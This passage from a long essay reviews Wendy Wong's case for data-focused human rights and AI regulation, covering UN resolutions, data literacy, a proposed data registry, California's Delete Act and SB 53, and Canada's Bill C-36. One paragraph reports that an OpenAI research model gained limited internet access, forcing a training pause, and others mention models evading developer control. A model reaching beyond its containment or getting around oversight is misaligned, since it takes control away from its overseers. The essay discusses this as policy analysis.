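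Due diligence suits Wong's purposes better than consent. Amazon can meet a duty to its customers by getting the buyer of a Ring doorbell to accept its terms, but under the Principles it should also consider the children and commuters the doorbell films. The Principles create no new legal obligations, however, so those people could not sue Amazon for failing to consider them.

The Human Rights Council returned to the subject on 6 October 2026, when it adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted only to AI. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany writes that thirteen states sponsored the text and that the Council adopted it without a vote. The resolution affirms that international law applies to AI from design to use, and it calls on states to consider human rights when they write their own AI rules and to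 take appropriate measures against harm. For companies, it again relies on due diligence and impact assessments. The preamble places human dignity and human agency at the centre of AI design and governance, which is close to Wong's emphasis on dignity and autonomy.

Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it "falls short in several ways". One limit is that Council resolutions do not bind states, let alone companies. A government could "consider" human rights, decide that its AI industry matters more and still have done what the Council asked. The resolution passed without a vote, which suggests that states broadly agreed on the language, but also that accepting it required very little of them.

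Human rights can still bind companies. States can write the duties into their own law, as France did in 2017 when it required its largest companies to plan for and prevent serious human rights abuses and let people take them to court if they failed. In Mario Costeja González's case against Google, the EU's Court of Justice relied on the rights to privacy and data protection in the Charter of Fundamental Rights to interpret a data protection law that applied to Google. Google had to change its search results because of one man's fundamental rights. This worked because the EU had both a law and a court to enforce it. Where a government has no interest in regulating a company, or wants the same data for itself, people have to rely on the company's promises.

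### Land mines, torture and facial recognition

Wong answers the legal objection by arguing that NGOs have changed conduct through norms before, as with torture and land mines. But Wong admits that human rights are "far from a silver bullet" and that declaring them is different from experiencing them.

In both of Wong's precedents, activists mainly pressured governments. Amnesty International, the subject of her dissertation, launched a campaign against torture in 1972, and the UN adopted a convention against it in 1984. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992, and within five years governments had agreed on a treaty that bans its members from using, making or stockpiling anti-personnel mines. These campaigns suggest that NGOs could help to win treaties or laws on data, but they are weaker evidence that a norm can restrain a company without a law.

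Both norms have also given way under pressure. After the attacks of September 2001, US officials approved waterboarding while government lawyers argued that it was not torture. Wong could reply that the officials would not have needed those lawyers if the norm had no force, but interrogators still waterboarded prisoners. The United States, Russia and China never joined the land mine treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states joined but left after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they thought they might need the mines.

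The land mine campaign did influence some companies. In 1997 Human Rights Watch pressed American manufacturers to stop supplying parts for mines, and Motorola agreed. But mines were a tiny part of Motorola's business. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising that depends on data about people, so it would have far more to lose by giving in to a similar campaign.

Facial recognition is a closer comparison. Researchers had shown that commercial systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, and civil liberties groups had campaigned for years against police use. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to US police until there was a federal law, and Amazon paused police use of its system for a year and later extended the pause. Public pressure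 led all three companies to restrict their sales within a few days, without any statute requiring it.

American police forces continued to use facial recognition because they could buy it from companies such as Clearview AI, which built its database by copying billions of photographs from the internet. Norms work best on companies that have a public reputation and other products to sell. Wong's definition of Big Tech includes many little-known firms, and a tenant-screening company that most renters have never heard of has little reason to fear a boycott. Even a famous company may change course when political pressure changes, as Meta did in January 2025. Campaigns can therefore win concessions quickly, but it takes a law to extend those concessions to less visible companies and to stop famous ones from withdrawing them.

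### Data literacy and the public library

In her seventh chapter, Wong argues for a human right to data literacy, the ability to understand how data are made and used, because people are unlikely to campaign over practices they do not understand. She treats this right as an extension of the existing right to education. Without data literacy, she writes, the conversation about datafication will "inevitably fall to" Big Tech.

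Wong's practical proposals are modest. She told the Next Big Idea Club that community programmes already teach people how data are created and why the choice of sources matters, without trying to turn them into data scientists. She wants schools to teach the subject too, and says Estonia is leading the way. Because new curricula take time, she also favours using public libraries, which are already open to people of every age and helped earlier generations learn to read. She made this case to library workers in November 2025, in a talk that the British Columbia Library Association advertised as *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*.

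This may make people responsible for protecting themselves from companies that have far more money and information. Some of Wong's audience understood her this way. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *A new generation reflects on data and human rights*, a student who attended the 2023 book launch said that Wong had stressed being data literate "so we can reduce our digital footprint". Elise Corbin, a computer science student, replied that programmers should also learn to ask whether their technologies help people. Wong agrees and wants engineers' training to cover how their work affects society.

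Wong's story of the Madeups shows how little individual knowledge can achieve. Claire, who counted the fifty cameras, teaches mathematics and used to develop software. She is probably the most data-literate person on her street, but she can still switch off only her own doorbell.

*The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), by the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker, reported an experiment with undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who presumably knew more about computers than most people. Those offered a free pizza became much more willing to hand over their friends' email addresses. The experiment did not test the effect of teaching, but it suggests that knowledge does little to stop people giving up data, including other people's, when the reward is immediate.

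Teaching can improve judgement, at least for a while. In a study published in 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues tested short tips on spotting false news in the United States and India. The tips helped Americans and highly educated Indians tell false headlines from mainstream ones, but had no effect among people in a largely rural part of northern India. A right to data literacy would have to reach people like those rural residents, who are also harder to reach through a library. The study measured what people believed about headlines, not how they handle data or whether they demand better rules.

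Wong has a good answer to the complaint about burdening individuals. Poon's review quotes her objection that discussions of digital literacy focus too much on individuals and neglect communities, governments and companies. On this view, Claire's knowledge matters mainly because she might persuade her neighbours to ask the city for a rule on cameras that film the pavement, and less because she can reduce her own footprint. A better test of a literacy programme would be whether the people it taught went on to make such demands, which the two experiments do not establish.

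Data literacy is also more useful when institutions let people act on it. Estonians can log in to a government website that shows, for many of their official records, which public bodies have looked at them. They can complain if an official had no good reason to look. Someone who understands data well but lives where no such log exists may suspect that their records are being viewed, but can't check.

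### Citizens or stakeholders

Reviewers have mostly praised Wong's book, and few have argued with it at length. The publisher's page quotes Science on her "refreshing and nuanced view of data" and the Journal of Democracy, which calls the book "a necessary first step toward data literacy and advocacy". Poon was also persuaded, though she called widespread data literacy a "lofty goal". The law professors Richard Haigh and Dan Priel introduced Wong as making a strong case for rethinking human rights when they interviewed her for their podcast Beyond Law in April 2025.

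Al Akbar, the main critic, doubts in the review that individual rights can deal with collective harms, and argues that Wong's language of human rights misses what datafication does to citizenship. Al Akbar draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who warned that the logic of markets and bureaucracies can take over parts of life that people used to manage by talking to one another. Al Akbar argues that when states and companies know people mainly as scores and predictions, people no longer take part in decisions as citizens who can speak and argue, so the gravest danger may be to democracy rather than to privacy.

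This criticism applies to Wong's preference for "data stakeholder" over "data citizen". Nobody is a citizen of Meta, but the people who use its products are citizens of states, and states have imposed the most durable limits on technology companies so far. Wong's own remedy, data literacy, also depends on states, since governments fund the schools and public libraries that would teach it. Besides asking Meta to listen as stakeholders, people can vote as citizens for a legislature that makes it listen. Costeja, for example, began by complaining to Spain's data protection agency, which could take on Google because Spanish legislators had given it that power.

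## Whether regulating data can make AI safe

Wong thinks governments should also use data law to make AI safe. In spring 2023, thousands of people, including leading AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In The Globe and Mail that May, Wong supported a pause, a broader measure than data law, so that people could address how AI affects human rights, according to UBC News' *Putting AI on pause gives us time to regroup around human rights*.

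Many who signed the letter feared that people would lose control of AI. Wong has shown less interest in that danger. In her interview with The Creative Process, the interviewer raised the possibility of superintelligence within a decade and asked how to restrain the companies building it. Wong replied that people are data stakeholders and that companies should practise data minimisation, collecting only the data they need. Later she said she would rather think about life now than about a projected future of "killer robots". She would not apply data minimisation to climate science, where more measurements help researchers understand the planet.

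### A registry for sensitive data

Wong made her most detailed proposal in The Conversation in May 2024, soon after Canada announced $2.4 billion for AI, including money for a safety institute. She divides AI into algorithms, data and computing resources ("compute"). She argues that algorithms and compute change too quickly for governments to keep up, but that governments have long experience with data. They run censuses and control who sees the results. In Canada and the United States, researchers have to go through designated university data centres to see individual census responses.

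Wong concludes that governments should decide which data about people are too risky for companies to collect, and whether some should exist at all. A company that wanted potentially sensitive data would apply to a national or global registry and explain why it needed them. The registry could refuse, or approve the application for a limited time or purpose. Regulators could use its records to detect unauthorised collection and punish the companies responsible. She wants the process to be onerous, so that companies will sometimes decide that the data are not worth the paperwork.

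Parley, an invented company, runs a chatbot with five million users. They ask it about software bugs, debts and illnesses, and Parley applies to the registry to train its next model on two years of their conversations. The registry approves the conversations about software, for training only and for one year, and refuses the rest because Parley cannot explain why it needs people's medical worries. If an inspector later finds medical conversations in the training data, or if Parley uses the approved conversations to target advertising, Parley pays a fine.

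This would protect people whom consent does not. Suppose a user tells the chatbot about her sister's depression. The user accepted Parley's terms but her sister never did, and the registry's refusal covers them both. The time limit is less useful. Parley can delete the conversations after a year, but engineers cannot easily remove what a trained model has learned from them, so the registry has to decide correctly before training starts. A strict refusal could make the chatbot more dangerous, because Parley has to read some conversations about illness to find out whether the chatbot gives harmful advice. The registry would therefore need to allow testing on data that it bars from training.

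Wong's reason for starting with data is weaker than the proposal itself. Guarding its own census returns well doesn't show that a government can check what Parley does on private servers. Compute may be easier to regulate than data. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies make and which regulators can count. Data are much easier to copy and hide, as Wong's own account of stickiness implies.

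She also argues that existing AI laws concentrate on applications and neglect the data behind them. The European Union's AI Act bans several uses of AI, including some systems that predict crime, but Wong objects that banning a system does not remove the data companies have already collected. She is right about most of the bans, but the Act also prohibits indiscriminate scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. It sets standards for the data used to train high-risk systems, and the GDPR already requires companies to limit personal data to what they need. Under the GDPR, though, a company usually decides what it needs and a regulator checks later, if at all, whereas Wong's registry would have the regulator decide first.

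### Experience in Europe and California

The EU once had a similar register. Its 1995 data protection directive required organisations to notify a national authority when they processed personal data, with some exceptions. The GDPR abolished this general duty. According to GDPR.eu's *Recital 89 Elimination of the general reporting requirement*, notification had created administrative and financial burdens without always improving protection. Organisations now have to assess the risks of the processing most likely to harm people's rights, and must consult the regulator before processing only if they cannot reduce a high risk.

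Wong could answer that the old authorities mostly received notices, while her registry could refuse permission and would deal only with potentially sensitive data. But her theory of stickiness makes that category very hard to limit. If location data from two apps can identify a person, ordinary records become sensitive when combined. A registry covering all such records would receive nearly as many forms as the European authorities did, while one covering only obvious cases, such as medical files and faces, would miss the mundane data that concern Wong most.

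California's Delete Act is more encouraging evidence. It applies to data brokers, which sell information about people who did not give it to them directly. Brokers must register with the state, and since January 2026 residents have been able to ask all registered brokers at once to erase their data through a free website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). In June, CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reported 581 registered brokers, the most since the register opened in 2020.

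Before DROP, people had to approach each broker separately, and few did. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026) found that 145 brokers reported no deletion requests for 2024 and another 130 reported fewer than 100, together nearly half of the register. MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026) reported that more than 500,000 Californians had signed up for DROP by late August 2026. That is a large improvement, but only a little over 1% of the state's population, even though the agency had spent nearly $8 million on publicity.

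Brokers have had to process the requests since 1 August. They must do so again every 45 days and delete any of the same information they have reacquired, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion obligations under DROP are here* explains. This addresses part of Wong's worry that copies keep circulating after a deletion. The penalty is $200 per request per day. Barnes & Thornburg's *California's DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* (2026) calculates that a broker that ignored 5,000 valid requests for 45 days could owe $45 million.

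The fines so far have been much smaller. Rutan & Tucker's *California Data Broker Developments* lists three from August and early September 2026, ranging from $36,400 to $116,490, each at least partly for registering late or not at all. These fines show that the state is looking for brokers that haven't registered, but they don't yet show whether registered brokers delete the data they should.

California's experience supports only part of Wong's plan. A data broker there has to register but does not have to justify collecting data, and officials cannot refuse to register it for having a poor purpose. The law would generally not cover Parley, since its users give it their conversations directly.

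### Dangers that do not depend on personal data

A more basic objection is that the most serious risks of AI come from what capable models can do. A model might help someone build a biological weapon, break into a power grid or evade its developers' control, and it could learn the necessary skills from textbooks and public code. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), the AI researcher Samuel Bowman argued that models predictably become more capable as developers invest more, but that developers often cannot predict which specific abilities will appear and have no reliable way to steer the models' behaviour. If so, an inspector could approve every record in the training data and still not know whether the finished model was safe. Wong published a reply to Bowman, *Don't Forget That There Are People in the Data*, in the journal *Critical AI* in June 2025.

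California and New York have passed laws for this kind of risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The largest of them must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law will require similar plans from large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and incident reports within 72 hours.

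In September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains such models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to test the containment continually. A data registry would not have caught this failure, because the risk came from what the model could do and which systems it could reach. The risk would have been the same if OpenAI had used no private conversations to train the model.

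SB 53 targets the right problem, since it requires large developers to consider the risks of models they use only internally, including models that get around human oversight. But most of the incidents developers must report involve death or injury, or a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report a model that reached the internet briefly and hurt nobody.

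Restricting data can reduce some catastrophic risks, but the relevant data are not about people. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material on dangerous biology from the text used to train language models. The resulting models lacked this knowledge even after as many as 10,000 steps of further training on such material, and their other abilities suffered little. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so the method needs other safeguards too. A registry could in principle also control data about viruses, but the values of autonomy, dignity, equality and community would be of little use in deciding which data to restrict.

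### Harms that safety laws miss

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition excludes the harms to nearly everyone in Wong's book. The software that merged Samantha Johnson's records with those of five other women could cause a renter to lose her home, which is far below either threshold, and its makers did not need a frontier model to build it. A registry could make accurate matching a condition of a screening company's permission to collect records. It could also stop a company from building a chatbot out of a dead woman's messages, even if the underlying model were harmless.

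More capable models also make ordinary data more revealing. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models people's Reddit comments and asked them to infer personal details such as location, income and sex. The best model, GPT-4, got about 85% right on its first guess. A person might reveal their home city by complaining about a particular road junction. Safety laws for the most powerful models do not address this kind of inference because they focus on catastrophic harms.

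The experiment supports Wong's concern about mundane data, but it also shows that controlling training data is not enough. A model can profile people who never appeared in its training data, using comments they posted years earlier for another purpose. The registry would have to examine applications to analyse existing data as well as to collect new data. Wong's idea of approving data for limited purposes would cover such analysis, but the restrictions on "incoming data" that she emphasises would not.

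### Models that need less data

In 2024 Wong hoped governments could encourage AI that learns from less data. She noted that children learn language from far fewer words than large language models do, and that researchers were getting good results from smaller models. Microsoft's phi-1, a small programming model released in 2023, seemed to justify this hope. Its makers trained it on about seven billion tokens, or fragments of text, selected or generated to resemble a good textbook. It matched some much larger models on simple coding tests.

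Developers have mostly used more training data since then. Microsoft trained phi-4, a more general model released in December 2024, on about ten trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen team used about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. Small models have improved a lot, but largely because developers train them on more text or on the outputs of bigger models. Wong may also have lowered her expectations. McMaster University (2025) advertised her lecture there that September with the words "Our data-intensive world is here to stay".

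However, developers have found ways to improve models without collecting more human writing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason better by attempting maths and programming problems and being rewarded for correct answers. This method is good for privacy, because a company that can use it to improve its model has less reason to use its customers' conversations. But it also weakens Wong's case that data rules can make AI safe, because limiting data about people does less to restrain a model whose abilities depend less on those data.

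Using less data does not always mean intruding less, either. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues taught a model to link words with objects using only 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one small child. That is a tiny fraction of the data used to train a large language model, but it is an intimate record of one family's life.

### Canada's choice

Canada has ended up regulating data before AI, much as Wong recommends, though for different reasons. In 2022 the government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in the same bill as a new privacy law. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) reports that critics widely attacked the combination, which slowed the bill's progress. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* explains that the government has since decided to deal with AI's risks through targeted laws,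 including privacy reform, rather than a general AI act. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, wanted to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Canada still has no meaningful AI regulation*.

In October 2025, while the Canadian government was preparing a national AI strategy, Wong and Valérie Kindarji published *Canada's AI strategy must not leave citizens behind* in The Montreal Gazette. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a member of the task force advising on the strategy wrote that only four of the task force's thirty members focused on safety.

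Canada's AI strategy, *AI for All*, appeared on 4 June 2026. In *Canada's AI strategy reads like old news* (The Source, 2026), Wong objected that the strategy calls data about Canadians a "strategic national asset" but says very little about how the government will look after them. She calculated that about $2.1 billion of its $2.3 billion would go to building and spreading AI, compared with $50 million for safety research. Spending is an imperfect measure of protection, since a strict law can cost a government very little. Her complaint about the word "asset" is stronger, because calling people's data an asset treats it as a resource for the country to exploit and gives those people no say.

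Other critics focused on rights. Cynthia Khoo, a senior fellow at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group, argued that the strategy leaves individuals to protect themselves, according to the Citizen Lab's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026). Hubert (2026), in *A Day Late and a Dollar Short*, bases a broader objection on the human right to benefit from scientific progress, in the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. Hubert argues that this right includes taking part in decisions about a technology before it is widely deployed. Communities can now oppose a data centre, but only after companies have decided what the AI is for. Wong's data stakeholders would have a say in how companies use their data. Hubert's argument is a better response to incidents like OpenAI's because it would also give people a say in whether a company should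 build a system that uses no personal data.

Some of what Wong wants is in Bill C-36, the privacy bill that Solomon introduced on 15 June. Even with a person's consent, companies could use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The definition of personal information would include what a company infers about someone, so it would probably cover guesses like those in Staab's experiment. People could ask a human employee to review an automated decision that seriously affects them. The regulator could impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater, and fines for the most serious offences could reach $25 million or 5%.

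The bill would also make some data easier to use. Under its "legitimate interest" exception, Parley might be able to train on its users' conversations without their consent. It would first have to assess the risks in writing and reduce those it could foresee, but the regulator would see the assessment only on request. Under Wong's registry, Parley would have to wait for an answer. In *Proposed Bill C-36, Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, Tamir Israel of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association argues that the bill puts "scant constraints on AI" and makes commercial interests a core consideration in applying the law. The regulator would indeed have to weigh economic growth and innovation alongside privacy.

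Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that the bill was still before Parliament in September. It depends on a second bill, on online harms, to create the commission that would enforce it. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) expects the many steps involved to delay any substantive privacy reform for Canadians until 2030 or later.
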